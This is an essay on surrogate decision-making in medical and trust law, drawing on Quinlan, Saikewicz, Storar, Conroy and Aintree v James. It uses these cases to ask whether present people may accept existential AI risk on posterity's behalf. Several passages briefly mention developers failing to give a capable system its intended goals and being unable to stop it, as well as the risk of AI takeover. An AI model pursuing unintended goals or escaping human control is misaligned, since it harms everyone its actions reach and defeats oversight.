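# Surrogate decision-making for people who cannot consent, as a model for accepting AI risk on behalf of posterity

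## Decisions for people who cannot consent, and the choice about advanced AI

Surrogate decision-making means deciding for people who cannot decide for themselves. Relatives and doctors do it for unconscious patients, parents do it for young children, and judges sometimes do it for adults with severe mental disabilities or for the unborn beneficiaries of a family trust. The person or court that decides is the surrogate. Judges and medical ethicists have developed fairly detailed rules on when a surrogate may choose something dangerous. Those rules might also bear on the much larger question of whether people now alive may develop advanced artificial intelligence, at some risk to humanity's survival, to protect posterity from pandemics, wars and other dangers. Posterity here means people who do not yet exist but may exist later, so nobody can ask them what they think.

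### What consent does, and what happens without it

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person. A surgeon may open the abdomen of a patient who has agreed to it, but would wrong the patient by making the same incision without that agreement, however skilfully. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a competent adult who consents permits what would otherwise violate their rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* reports that many philosophers call this effect moral "magic". It also gives the usual conditions for valid consent: the person must have capacity, know enough about what is proposed and agree voluntarily.

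The common law reflects the same idea. A leading English authority is *F v West Berkshire Health Authority and another* (1989), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's final court of appeal. Lord Brandon began with the rule that a doctor who treats an adult of sound mind without consent, using any physical force at all, commits the tort of trespass to the person.

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so a person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. F, the woman in the 1989 case, was 36 and had the general mental capacity of a child of four or five. She could show which people, food and clothes she liked, but she could not understand what pregnancy or birth meant, and she could not consent to the sterilisation the court had to consider.

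If treatment were lawful only with consent, nobody could operate on F, or on a driver who arrives unconscious after a crash. Lord Brandon thought the common law would be "seriously defective" if it offered no solution to this. He held that a doctor may treat adults who cannot consent if the treatment is in their best interests, because someone qualified has to decide for them and they would otherwise go without care they need and are entitled to. Lord Bridge found it intolerable that doctors might face a claim for trespass if they treated such a patient and might breach a duty of care if they did not.

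Both speeches rest on the observation that doing nothing also affects a patient without his consent. The unconscious driver has agreed neither to surgery nor to bleeding to death in the corridor. The lack of consent alone therefore cannot justify withholding surgery, and the doctor has to decide on other grounds.

Necessity, the legal justification for treating without consent when treatment is needed and consent cannot be obtained, does not allow doctors to overrule a patient who has refused. In *Airedale vs Bland*, a later House of Lords case about a patient in a persistent vegetative state, the court accepted that a person of sound mind may decline treatment even if they will die as a result, and may do so in advance by clear instructions.

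For silent patients, surrogates usually look for guidance in a fixed order, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out as the orthodox legal view:

1. The surrogate follows the person's own earlier instructions, such as a living will, if there are any.
2. Failing that, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, the standard that tells a surrogate to choose what the person would have chosen.
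3. If nothing shows what that would have been, the surrogate turns to best interests, the standard that tells a surrogate to choose what is best for the person, all things considered.

Surrogates normally decide according to best interests for a never-competent patient, who has never had capacity and so has left no considered wishes to follow. Posterity seems at first to be a patient of this kind, except that most of its members will have capacity once they exist, too late for this decision.

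### The choice about AI in three quantities

Three probabilities are enough to describe the choice in outline:

- AI catastrophe risk (a) is the probability that developing advanced AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.
- Background risk (b) is the probability that other dangers do the same if nobody develops advanced AI.
- Residual risk (c) is the probability that other dangers still do so after people have developed advanced AI safely.

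The wording about ruined prospects follows a standard definition of existential risk, which includes both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of a good future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) discusses this definition.

Advanced AI might make c much smaller than b. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could advise governments on the likely results of their largest decisions and help them avoid wars and counter new biological weapons. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) credits a 2008 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky with the similar idea that safe and powerful AI could automate preventive measures against other catastrophes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps people's reasoning in the public debate about AI risk, found the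 claim that superintelligence would solve humanity's existential threats in six chains of argument from five speakers.

The same technology is also dangerous, because its developers might fail to give a very capable system the goals they intended and then be unable to stop it. Bostrom adds that systems just short of full generality could spread the means of making biological weapons or help set off a major war. Such deaths belong under a because developing AI would have led to them, even though the immediate cause would be a virus or a missile.

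Humanity gets safely through the development of AI with probability 1 − a, and after that it still faces c. Developing AI therefore lowers the total risk of catastrophe only if

a + (1 − a)c < b.

The result depends heavily on c. In 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from advanced AI, leaving 14 for everything else. If, purely for illustration, a is 5% and b is 14%, then safe AI that removed all other dangers would cut the total from 14% to 5%. If c were 10%, the total would be 14.5%, and the attempt would leave posterity slightly worse off. The risk is the same either way when c is about 9.5%.

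Nick Beckstead's *Simple DTD model* (2015) used the survey to estimate whether faster progress in AI would raise or lower the risk of extinction. *Differential technological development*, by the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explains that the model spreads the other risks evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, so each year sooner that AI arrives removes about 0.16 percentage points of them. If twenty more years of safety research would have halved the AI risk, each lost year of research adds 0.125 points, so faster progress slightly lowers the total risk. But the model assumes that c, the other risk that remains once safe AI exists, is negligible. Beckstead gave reasons to doubt this, including that nuclear and other advanced weapons could still do enormous damage in a world with safe AI. He also had little confidence in the survey estimates.

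There is also disagreement about a. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the danger seriously partly because many leading experts, a good number of them independent of the industry, signed a statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions leading arguments for a large risk. Such doubts make a surrogate's task easier, because a small risk is easier to accept on someone else's behalf. But anyone who doubts the danger because they doubt that AI will become so powerful should also expect less protection from it, which moves c back up towards b.

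Society could also build AI later, rather than now or never, much as a surrogate can delay a decision when the patient can safely wait. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt until developers can build superintelligence safely, and treats this as the only acceptable answer to the risk of an AI takeover. A halt would leave posterity exposed to the background dangers for longer, in the hope that *a* would be lower when it ended.

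### People who could be asked and people who could not

The choice about advanced AI puts both living people and posterity at risk, but the rules for surrogates apply straightforwardly only to posterity. Most adults alive today have capacity, so researchers can ask them about the choice, and some have. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked respondents to choose between accelerating AI progress, keeping its current rate, slowing it and pausing it indefinitely, though answering a survey falls far short of giving consent. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) treats the acceptable level of existential risk as a question for whole societies, and notes that the Asilomar AI Principles, which experts drew up in 2017, lacked broader public input. Incapacity is no excuse for failing to consult living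 adults, whatever other excuses there may be. A doctor likewise cannot appoint a surrogate for a lucid patient merely to avoid an awkward conversation.

Developing advanced AI may not require the consent of every living person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informed consent observes that governments change traffic rules in ways that affect how many people die on the roads, and hardly anyone thinks each citizen has to consent. But it also finds that the need for robust consent tends to be greater when an intervention is riskier, more consequential or more controversial, and when those carrying it out have greater conflicts of interest. Developing superintelligence is closer to major surgery than to a new speed limit on each of these counts. Surrogate rules do not settle whether elections or treaties could replace individual consent, which is a question about political authority.

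Posterity is in a different position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* (2003) describes a permanent imbalance of power, in which present people can greatly harm remote generations, who cannot influence them in return. The entry also holds that present people can owe something to future people without knowing who they will be, since anyone who lives will need, for example, the means of subsistence. Posterity has not consented to the background dangers either. An editorial in the Intergenerational Justice Review (2025) objects that nuclear stockpiles expose future generations to risks that they never agreed to and cannot easily escape. In this respect, future generations resemble the driver in the corridor, who has agreed neither to the operation nor to going without it.

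The two groups also stand to gain different things. Bostrom calculates that if superintelligence raised the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive from 40 years to 1,400, launching it would lengthen their expected lives at any risk of annihilation below about 97%. Nearly all of that tolerance for risk comes from the years that present people would themselves gain, so a surrogate for posterity cannot use the 97% figure. As far as protection from catastrophe goes, posterity's gain or loss depends on how far c falls below b and how large a is.

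### The argument, and where it could fail

Put in steps, the argument from surrogate decision-making runs as follows:

1. Posterity cannot consent to the risk from advanced AI, or to the background risk.
2. An unconscious patient cannot consent either, whether to treatment or to going without it.
3. A surrogate may accept a danger for such a patient in order to avert a worse one.
4. Developing advanced AI would expose posterity to one danger in order to avert a worse one.
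5. Present people stand to posterity as a surrogate stands to a patient.
6. So present people may accept AI risk for posterity.

No published work appears to make the whole argument. Bostrom comes closest. He insists that both paths are dangerous and compares superintelligence with risky surgery, but the patient in his comparison decides for himself, and he leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. *Artificial intelligence, existential risk and equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) calls for a "multigenerational bioethics". *Meta-surrogate decision making and artificial intelligence* (Earp, 2022) discusses both surrogates and AI, but treats AI as a tool for predicting what incapacitated patients would want. An older literature, which includes *Consent and nuclear waste disposal* (Shrader-Frechette, 1993), deals with hazards that outlast the people who create them.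 The premises about patients come from case law and medical ethics, and the premise that AI would avert a worse danger comes from the debate on existential risk. Treating present people as posterity's surrogates, in the sense that doctors and judges would recognise, is a new application of the rules for surrogate decisions, and it needs the most defence.

The argument could fail at several points. Surrogates prefer to follow a person's own wishes, but people who have never existed have left none, so substituted judgment may be impossible. The best-interests standard does not depend on recorded wishes, but it does require some idea of what will be good for people whose lives nobody can yet describe. Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn, in *Why and How Should We Represent Future Generations in Policy Making?*, argue that anyone who wants to take the rights of future generations into account needs such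 an idea too. Emergency treatment depends on necessity, and a decision that could wait for years may not count as an emergency. Advanced AI would also be an untested treatment, and humanity may not be ill enough to justify one. Even if a surrogate may endanger a patient to save her life, the surrogate may have no right to endanger her in order to improve it, and AI is promoted as a way to do both.

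Trust law supplies a precedent for deciding on behalf of the unborn, but the judges in those cases were risking money. Even where the odds favour a gamble, a cautious person may decline it, and nobody knows how cautious posterity would be. The decision about AI also affects who will exist, unlike a surgeon's decision about an existing patient. The surrogates have interests of their own, too. Lord Brandon wanted a judge to look at sterilisation cases partly because someone might arrange the operation for "improper reasons or with improper motives". People who decide to go ahead with AI may hope to live longer, and some may hope to make a great deal of money.

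## Substituted judgment: deciding as the person would have decided

Substituted judgment began as a rule about money. In *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816), the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, allowed a gift from the estate of a man named Hinde, who had lost his reason. Hinde had no legal duty to support the recipient, and a guardian considering only Hinde's own advantage would have found the gift hard to justify. Justice Liacos (1977) later wrote in *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz* that the court had put itself as nearly as possible in Hinde's place and acted on the motives that would have moved him.

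American judges extended the idea from a person's property to their body. Liacos cites a 1969 Kentucky decision that let surgeons take a kidney for transplant from a man who could not consent. The court thought the donor and recipient would both benefit because of their relationship, so it presumed the donor would have agreed if he had been competent.

Karen Ann Quinlan's case brought the standard to public attention. In April 1975, when she was 21, she stopped breathing for at least two periods of fifteen minutes. The resulting brain damage left her in a persistent vegetative state, on a respirator, and no known treatment could restore her awareness. Her father asked the New Jersey courts to make him her guardian, with the power to have the respirator switched off. Her doctors, the hospital and the state opposed him.

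Karen Quinlan had reportedly told friends, when talking about other people who were dying, that she would not want doctors to prolong her life in this way. Chief Justice Hughes (1976), in *In Re Quinlan*, agreed with the trial judge that these remarks were too remote and impersonal to carry much weight. But he had no doubt that if Karen were briefly lucid and understood the condition she would soon return to, she could choose to stop the respirator. Since she could not decide for herself, he allowed her guardian and family to give their "best judgment" on whether she would make that choice. He wrote that society should accept their answer because the overwhelming majority of its members would choose the same for themselves or for those closest to them.

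In the most famous case on substituted judgment, Hughes relied on the family's opinion of the patient and on his own beliefs about people in general, and very little on anything the patient had said.

### Working out what someone would choose

In a more ordinary case, the surrogate starts with the person's statements about illness and treatment, and asks how recent and how serious they were. The person's values and conduct help fill the gaps. They may have held religious beliefs that bear on the treatment, for example, or turned down a similar operation before. The surrogate then imagines the person able to decide and informed of the diagnosis and the likely results of each option, and infers which option they would choose. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) suggests that most clinical ethicists have at some point asked what a patient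 would say "if we could talk to them right now". The philosopher Daniel Brudney, whose work the paper discusses, calls this the Hypothetical Question.

Brother Joseph Fox left about as much evidence of his wishes as a surrogate could hope for. He had belonged to a Catholic religious order for more than 66 years when his heart stopped during a hernia operation in 1979 and he too entered a vegetative state. Three years earlier, when his community formally discussed the Quinlan case, he had said that he wanted none of this "extraordinary business" done for him. He said so again a couple of months before the operation. Judge Wachtler (1981), in *Eichner v. Dillon*, required clear and convincing evidence of such wishes, the highest standard of proof in New York civil cases, and held that Fox's statements met it. Because Fox had made the choice himself, Wachtler saw no need to decide whether anyone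 else could have made it for him.

Surrogates often guess wrong about what a patient would want. Researchers usually measure this by describing an imaginary illness to a patient and asking whether they would want a certain treatment, then separately asking the surrogate to predict the answer. In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies of this kind and found that surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a question with two answers. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than others, nor did those who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) still gives an error rate of about one in three.

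In a 1998 study, Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a year in their present health they would give up for a shorter time in excellent health. About two-thirds would give up a month at most. Their surrogates tended to underestimate this reluctance. The surrogates presumably knew that the patients wanted both to live longer and to feel better, but they tended to misjudge how much of one the patients would trade for the other.

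*When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares these experiments to the *Newlywed Game*, a television quiz in which couples guess each other's answers, and argues that counting correct guesses has distracted researchers from how surrogates reach decisions. A daughter deciding for her father in intensive care may be doing something different from predicting his answer to a questionnaire. But if the justification for following her decision is that he would have made the same one, it matters a good deal how often surrogates choose as the patient would have.

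Software might predict patients' preferences better. Earp discusses a proposal to infer incapacitated patients' preferences from their sociodemographic characteristics, in effect from what similar people want. In 2024 Earp and colleagues argued for a personalised predictor that would learn from the individual's own writings and records. Sim and colleagues built a related prototype on a large language model and asked 15 people, all aged 40 or over, to train it as their proxy. The participants then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios in which their hearts might stop, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. The software's choices matched theirs 86.7% of the time.

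That figure looks much better than 68%, but the two are hard to compare. The sample was only fifteen people, and nobody tested their relatives on the same scenarios. The participants had also just told the software what they cared about. Both kinds of predictor need data, either about the patient or about people who resemble the patient in relevant ways.

### A man who had never been competent

Joseph Saikewicz could give hardly any evidence of what he would have wanted. In April 1976, doctors at the Belchertown State School in Massachusetts found that he had acute leukaemia. He was 67, had a mental age of about two years and eight months, and had lived in institutions since 1923. He was physically strong and generally healthy. He communicated by gestures and grunts and could not tell anyone whether he was in pain. The authorities traced two sisters, who preferred not to be involved.

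The disease was incurable. Chemotherapy offered him a 30 to 40% chance of remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months, but it would cause nausea, anaemia and a greater risk of infection. Without it he would probably die within weeks or months, and fairly painlessly. Treatment could require a drip for twelve or twenty-four hours a day for up to five days. The doctors expected that staff would have to restrain him, because he would not understand why he should leave the needle alone.

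The probate judge counted two points in favour of treating Saikewicz: chemotherapy might lengthen his life, and most people in his position choose to take that chance. The points against were his age, his inability to cooperate, the side effects, the low chance of remission, the certainty of immediate suffering and the quality of life he could expect even in remission. The judge ordered the school to withhold chemotherapy. The state's highest court upheld the order in July, and Saikewicz died of pneumonia in September, apparently without pain.

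In the full opinion, issued in 1977, Liacos argued that because a competent adult may refuse treatment of this kind, someone who has never been competent must have the same right, and a court has to exercise it for him. The court should decide as he would if he were competent, but also taking into account that he is, and will remain, incompetent. The imagined Saikewicz can weigh the odds, but he is choosing for a man who will not understand them.

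Because of this condition, the choice most patients make could not simply be applied to Saikewicz. Most leukaemia patients accept chemotherapy, but they know why they are suffering and what they may gain. Liacos wrote that a fair comparison would require asking people whether they would agree to something unfamiliar and painful, in strange surroundings and perhaps under restraint, for a benefit they could not understand. Nobody had done such a survey. Liacos also rejected any suggestion that Saikewicz's life was worth less because of his disability, and took the judge's phrase about quality of life to mean the pain and disorientation that treatment would bring.

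The decision seems humane, but it is hard to find much of Saikewicz's own judgment in it. Fear, pain and restraint decided the case, and a court could have weighed them just as well by asking what was best for him. His court-appointed guardian had asked that question and recommended against treatment. Liacos admitted that a court might have to rely more on objective criteria for a man who had never expressed himself, but he insisted that the aim was still to find out what this particular individual wanted and needed.

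The New York Court of Appeals rejected this approach in *In re Storar*, which Wachtler decided in the same opinion as Brother Fox's case. John Storar was 52 and had a mental age of about eighteen months. He was dying of bladder cancer and losing blood, so he needed a transfusion every eight to fifteen days. His mother, who visited him almost every day, asked the staff to stop the transfusions. He disliked them, and she believed he would want them to end. Two lower courts sided with her.

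Wachtler thought it unrealistic to ask what Storar would want if he were competent. He quoted an expert witness who had compared it to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" In Wachtler's view, Storar was mentally an infant, and the law should treat him as one. A parent may choose among reasonable treatments for a child but may not refuse one that the child needs to stay alive. The transfusions could not cure the cancer, but they did not cause excessive pain, and after them Storar could feed himself, walk and run. After his death, the court concluded that the transfusions should have continued.

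Judge Jones dissented on this part of the case. He pointed to the trial court's findings that staff had recently had to tie down Storar's arm during transfusions, and that his mother was closer than anyone else to feeling what he felt. These findings partly answer Wachtler's objection, because a person who has never had capacity can still have likes and dislikes, and someone who loves him can learn to read them. But when a man pulls at a needle, we learn only that he hates it, not whether he would put up with it for another month of walks. To know that, we would have to know what Storar would have wanted if he had understood death and time, and we can only guess.

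### Putting the question to posterity

A surrogate who tries to apply substituted judgment to the choice about advanced AI has no evidence to gather at the first step, because people who do not yet exist have no past statements, habits or dislikes, and no one who knows them. There was more evidence about Storar, who pulled at the needle and whose mother visited him every day. None of these judges had future generations in mind, so everything that follows about posterity is an extension of their reasoning.

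In one respect, though, posterity is better placed than either man. Storar was never competent and never could have been, but most future people will be competent adults who can understand a choice between dangers and say which they would have preferred. The question of what they would choose therefore has an answer, or at least will have one, and Wachtler's point about snow in summer does not apply to them. If the only difficulty were that we cannot ask them yet, posterity would resemble a competent patient who cannot be reached.

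A further difficulty is that the decision will help form the values that posterity uses to judge it. People who grow up with advanced AI may learn, work and form friendships in ways that nobody does now, and may take its advice on what is worth wanting. People who grow up without it will have different habits and hopes. Suppose each group would be glad of the choice its ancestors made. Then a surrogate does what the resulting people would have chosen whether AI is developed or not, and their later approval cannot settle which choice to make. If each group would instead envy the other, either choice goes against the wishes of the people who result. Substituted judgment therefore gives a usable answer only where both possible groups would choose the same thing.

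None of the medical cases is quite like this. Chemotherapy would have frightened Saikewicz, but it would hardly have changed his outlook on life. Brother Fox's convictions had been settled for decades. Severe dementia comes closer, because it can change what a person cares about. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Love and Liberalism in Surrogate Decision Making* (2024) raises the question of why anyone should follow the wishes of a "now-gone person" who will never return to appreciate it. But dementia changes the patient whatever the surrogate decides, and the surrogate can still consult the patient's earlier wishes, whereas posterity has none. Parents face a milder form of the same problem when they choose between a religious and a secular upbringing for a baby. Asking which one the baby would have chosen would not help them decide.

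### What almost everyone wants

The natural reply is that people have some preferences after almost any upbringing. Hardly anyone, with or without AI, wants to die in a catastrophe or see their children die in one. A surrogate who knew nothing else about posterity could still attribute that preference to it.

The case law gives this reply some support. Hughes relied on what most people would want when Karen Quinlan's own remarks proved too weak as evidence. Liacos held that the chance of a longer life mattered as much for Saikewicz as for anyone else, although Saikewicz had never said he wanted one. He also quoted the legal scholar John Robertson, who argued that when a person's preferences are unknown, one should use those a reasonable, competent person would have in the same situation. Evidence about people in general may even suit posterity better than it suited Saikewicz. Most people's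 acceptance of chemotherapy was weak evidence about him because he could not understand what was happening, whereas future adults will understand danger much as present adults do.

The shared preference for avoiding catastrophe is enough to decide some simple cases, even if a surrogate knows nothing else about what posterity would want. If the catastrophes on both sides were equally bad, all else were equal, and only the total probability mattered, anyone with that preference would choose the path with the lower total. With the earlier figures of 5% for AI and 14% for other dangers, and no residual risk, that path would be to develop AI.

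But everything else is not equal, partly because the risks arrive at different times. Suppose the 14% builds up at Beckstead's rate of about 0.16 percentage points a year, while developing AI brings its whole 5% at once and then removes the other dangers. For roughly the first thirty years, humanity would be more likely to have perished with AI than without it. After that, the comparison would reverse. People who would live in those thirty years and people who would live a century later could fear catastrophe equally and still want different decisions, so the answer can depend on which future people we ask.

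How much weight people give to the near future also matters. Bostrom lists the patient's tolerance for risk and rate of discounting future years among the factors that determine whether risky surgery is worthwhile. In his calculations for people now alive, discounting future years by 3% a year moves some borderline cases from launching superintelligence at once to waiting a little. With or without the discount, these people want to go on living, and the only difference is how much they value a distant year now. The surrogates of the patients over 80 misjudged something similar, even though they could have asked the patients.

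Saikewicz's case shows that a shared preference may settle little. Liacos accepted that a longer life would matter to him, and the judge found it highly likely that he would die sooner without treatment. In the court's view, chemotherapy was still the wrong choice for him because of what he would have to go through to get the extra time. Some patients who understood their position declined it. Presumably most of them wanted to live too, but they disagreed with the patients who accepted it about what a chance of remission was worth. Liacos wrote that a majority vote could not determine an individual's choice. A vote of present people about AI would have the further weakness that none of the voters belonged to posterity.

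A surrogate who fills the gap with a default attitude to risk, such as the one philosophers have proposed, is no longer reporting the person's choice. A default is for cases in which nobody knows what the person would choose. Massachusetts also had a default, which required doctors to treat unless the judge was persuaded that the patient would have refused. That rule makes sense when the treatment is likely to prolong life and the doubt is about whether the patient would want it. It does not carry over to advanced AI, because people disagree about whether AI would prolong humanity's survival or end it.

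## Best interests: deciding by what is good for the person

When nobody can work out what a person would have chosen, the surrogate has to ask what would be good for them. English judges had put this question in cases about sterilisation, bone marrow donation and the separation of conjoined twins, yet Fenwick (2002), in *Deconstructing and Reconstructing 'Best Interests'*, found that the meaning of the phrase remained obscure. Parliament did not define it in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales. Instead, section 4 of the Act tells surrogates how to go about deciding. They must consider all the relevant circumstances, and in particular:

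- whether the person is likely to have capacity for this decision later, and when
- the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote while they had capacity
- the beliefs, values and other factors that would probably have influenced them
- the views of carers, and of anyone the person has named.

The surrogate must also help the person take part as far as practicable, and must not judge their best interests merely by age, appearance or condition. When deciding about treatment that would keep the person alive, the surrogate must not be motivated by a wish to bring about their death. According to the Act's explanatory notes, no factor outranks the others, and the test is objective, so the answer may differ from what the person would have wanted.

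### David James and the meaning of welfare

David James had worked as a musician for more than fifty years. In May 2012, aged about 68, he went into hospital with a fairly minor problem, caught an infection and ended up on a ventilator. He then had a stroke and a cardiac arrest. By the autumn he could not make decisions about his treatment, and he was very unlikely ever to leave the critical care unit. But he recognised his wife and kissed her when she leaned over him. He smiled as he turned the pages of a newspaper, and he seemed to enjoy the videos on his son's phone.

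The hospital asked a judge to declare that, if James got worse, it would be in his best interests to go without three treatments: powerful drugs to raise his blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and resuscitation if his heart stopped. His doctors all agreed. An independent specialist had at first thought that even the existing treatment was inappropriate because James would never again function as a musician, but the specialist later withdrew this view. The family thought James got a lot of pleasure from their visits and would want to fight on, as he had with cancer.

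The judge refused the declaration in December 2012, partly because James had a close family life. About two weeks later the Court of Appeal granted it, after hearing that his condition had become much worse. He died on 31 December.

James's widow took the case to the Supreme Court. Lady Hale (2013), in *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James*, held that the first judge had applied the law correctly but that the Court of Appeal had reached the right outcome, given the new evidence. The Court of Appeal had called treatment futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or at least relieving James's life-threatening illness. Hale thought this set the standard too high. Treatment could do James some good without affecting the underlying disease, and recovery meant returning to a life that he would consider worthwhile. A surrogate therefore had to look at his welfare in the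 widest sense, "not just medical but social and psychological". Doctors can predict a treatment's physical effects, but the value to a patient of another month in intensive care also depends on things like who visits.

One of the appeal judges had suggested that, where James's own wishes were in doubt, the court should assume he would choose as a reasonable person would. Hale disagreed, because the purpose of the test is to see things from the patient's point of view. But she did not treat his wishes as decisive either, because "we cannot always have what we want" and a patient's earlier views might have changed under the strain of illness. A valid advance refusal of treatment binds English doctors, while a patient's other wishes are weighed with everything else that bears on his best interests.

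### Stricter tests for patients who left less evidence

The New Jersey Supreme Court had taken a more rigid approach in *Matter of Conroy* (1985). Claire Conroy was an 84-year-old nursing home resident with severe dementia. She could not speak and lay curled up in bed, with a feeding tube through her nose. She sometimes smiled when someone combed her hair, and she had pulled at the tube. Her doctors could not tell whether she was in pain. Her nephew and guardian asked the courts for permission to have the tube removed. She died while the case was before the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division (1983), but the Supreme Court decided it anyway.

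The judges admitted that they had been wrong, nine years earlier, to disregard what Karen Quinlan had told her friends. They also called it "naive" to base a decision on the patient's self-determination when nobody had adequate proof of her wishes. For nursing-home residents like Conroy, with severe and permanent impairments and about a year or less to live, they allowed a surrogate to stop life-sustaining treatment under any of three tests:

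1. Under the subjective test, it must be clear that this particular patient would have refused the treatment.
2. Under the limited-objective test, some trustworthy evidence that she would have refused is enough, but the pain of her life with treatment must also markedly outweigh the pleasure she still gets from it.
3. Under the pure-objective test, the surrogate needs no evidence of her wishes, but her pain must be so severe and unavoidable that treating her would be inhumane.

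The less a surrogate knows about the patient's wishes, the worse her condition has to be before the surrogate may let her die. The judges also refused to let anyone weigh a patient's personal worth or her value to other people, because they feared for isolated people with disabilities. If the evidence was unclear, the surrogate was to err on the side of preserving life.

Posterity has left no wishes, so it would fall under the strictest test. That test does not fit the choice about AI, because nobody proposes to let posterity die for its own good. The preference for preserving life is also little help when both options could be fatal. The court quoted the medical ethics writer D. Walton, who advised that people with a lot to lose should generally stick to the "safer, known way". Carrying on without advanced AI is certainly the known way, but on the survey figures used earlier, it is safer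 only if a good deal of the other danger would remain after AI.

### The best choice and the tolerable one

Parents do not always do what is best for their children, and usually nobody requires them to. In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, the paediatrician Douglas Diekema (2004) gives the example of a parent who takes the children along on a drive to get a coffee and a video. The trip exposes the children to some risk for the parent's convenience, but few people would say that the parent has to stay at home.

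Diekema concludes that best interests is the wrong standard for deciding when the state may overrule parents. Under his harm principle, the state should step in only when the parents' decision significantly increases the likelihood of serious harm compared with other options. His other conditions include that the harm is imminent and that the treatment is necessary, proven to work and not seriously dangerous itself.

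Suppose parents refuse the measles vaccine for a healthy child in a town where nearly everyone else has had it. Most doctors would say that vaccination is better for the child, and if they are right, a judge applying the best-interests standard could order it. Diekema would leave the decision to the parents because the child is unlikely to catch measles there, though an epidemic could change that. He also points out that the parents might dispute that vaccination is better for their child, who can rely on the neighbours' immunity and avoid the vaccine's small risk.

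English courts do not accept a harm threshold for disputes about a child's treatment. Archard, Cave and Brierley (2023), in *How should we decide how to treat the child*, defend the courts' position, arguing that a parent's freedom to run her own life does not extend to running someone else's, and that a parent can know everything her child likes without knowing what is best for him. Birchley (2015), in *Harm is all you need?*, doubts that harm is a clearer concept than best interests. He describes four English cases in which childless couples had come home from African clinics with babies they wrongly believed to be their own. All the couples looked after the babies very well, but one court permanently removed the child because growing up with a false story of his birth might harm him. In two other cases, the couple reportedly kept the baby. Diekema accepts that judgments of harm involve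 interpretation, but thinks they at least address the right question.

The two standards can also lead to different decisions about AI. In the earlier example with a residual risk of 10%, developing AI raised the total risk from 14% to 14.5%. A surrogate who had to choose the best option and cared only about survival would decline. Under the harm principle, the decision depends on whether the extra half a percentage point is significant. It is small compared with the 14% that posterity faces anyway, but it is an added chance of catastrophe for everyone, and far larger than any risk a parent takes by driving to a coffee shop.

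It is also unclear who would get the benefit of the doubt. Archard and colleagues point out that a harm threshold favours parents only if we already presume that parents should choose, and that it would favour doctors if we presumed that doctors should. AI developers and supporters of a halt could each claim the latitude given to parents, and the harm principle gives no reason to prefer either claim.

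Diekema's conditions on treatment would make it hard to impose advanced AI on someone whose guardian had refused it. He discusses Colin Newmark, a boy in Delaware with an aggressive lymphoma, whose Christian Scientist parents refused chemotherapy. He would die without the treatment, which offered less than a 40% chance of survival. The state's highest court let the refusal stand because the treatment was dangerous and likely to fail. AI has no record of protecting a civilisation from extinction, so it would also fail the condition of proven efficacy. However, in *Simms v An NHS Trust*, an English judge later allowed an untested treatment for two dying patients.

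### Protecting someone who has no wishes yet

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested that a surrogate for a child too young to have settled wishes should protect the child's "right to an open future". He used this term for the rights that children cannot use until they grow up, which adults hold in trust for them. In his example, which *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) repeats, someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates the child's future right to walk, whether or not the baby wants to walk yet.

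Every upbringing closes some options. A child who practises the violin for four hours a day will probably not become a gymnast, and it is hard to see how a parent could keep both options fully open. Millum argues in *No right to an open future* that there is no separate right of this kind, and that any sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. Even if Millum is right, the child in Feinberg's example has an interest worth protecting, because legs are useful in many different lives and do not grow back. Diekema cites a similar proposal by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, that we choose for children in a way that preserves their liberty, health and opportunity, because any rational person wants these whatever else they want.

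In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. He considers letting a trustee object for creatures that cannot weigh principles. The trustee asks what the creature could reasonably reject if it could understand the question. These objections have to come from the creature's interests, and the trustee has to compare them with the objections others would have to the alternative. A trustee for posterity therefore could not reject AI merely by showing that it was dangerous. He would have to compare the complaint of people whom AI would kill with the complaint of people who would die in a war or pandemic that AI would have prevented.

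Nobody has appointed a trustee to decide about AI risk on posterity's behalf. Even when the trustees are parents, Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, finds it unclear who grants the moral trust, how the trustees are selected and who the proper beneficiaries are.

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejects the best-interests standard for adults. Its General Comment No. 1 (2014), which interprets the UN disability convention, tells states to use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead when they cannot establish what a person wants. Disabled people have often had to live by other people's ideas of what was good for them. Under the committee's approach, the court would have had to take John Storar's dislike of his transfusions seriously as an expression of his will, and Judge Wachtler could not have dismissed it by comparing him to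 an infant.

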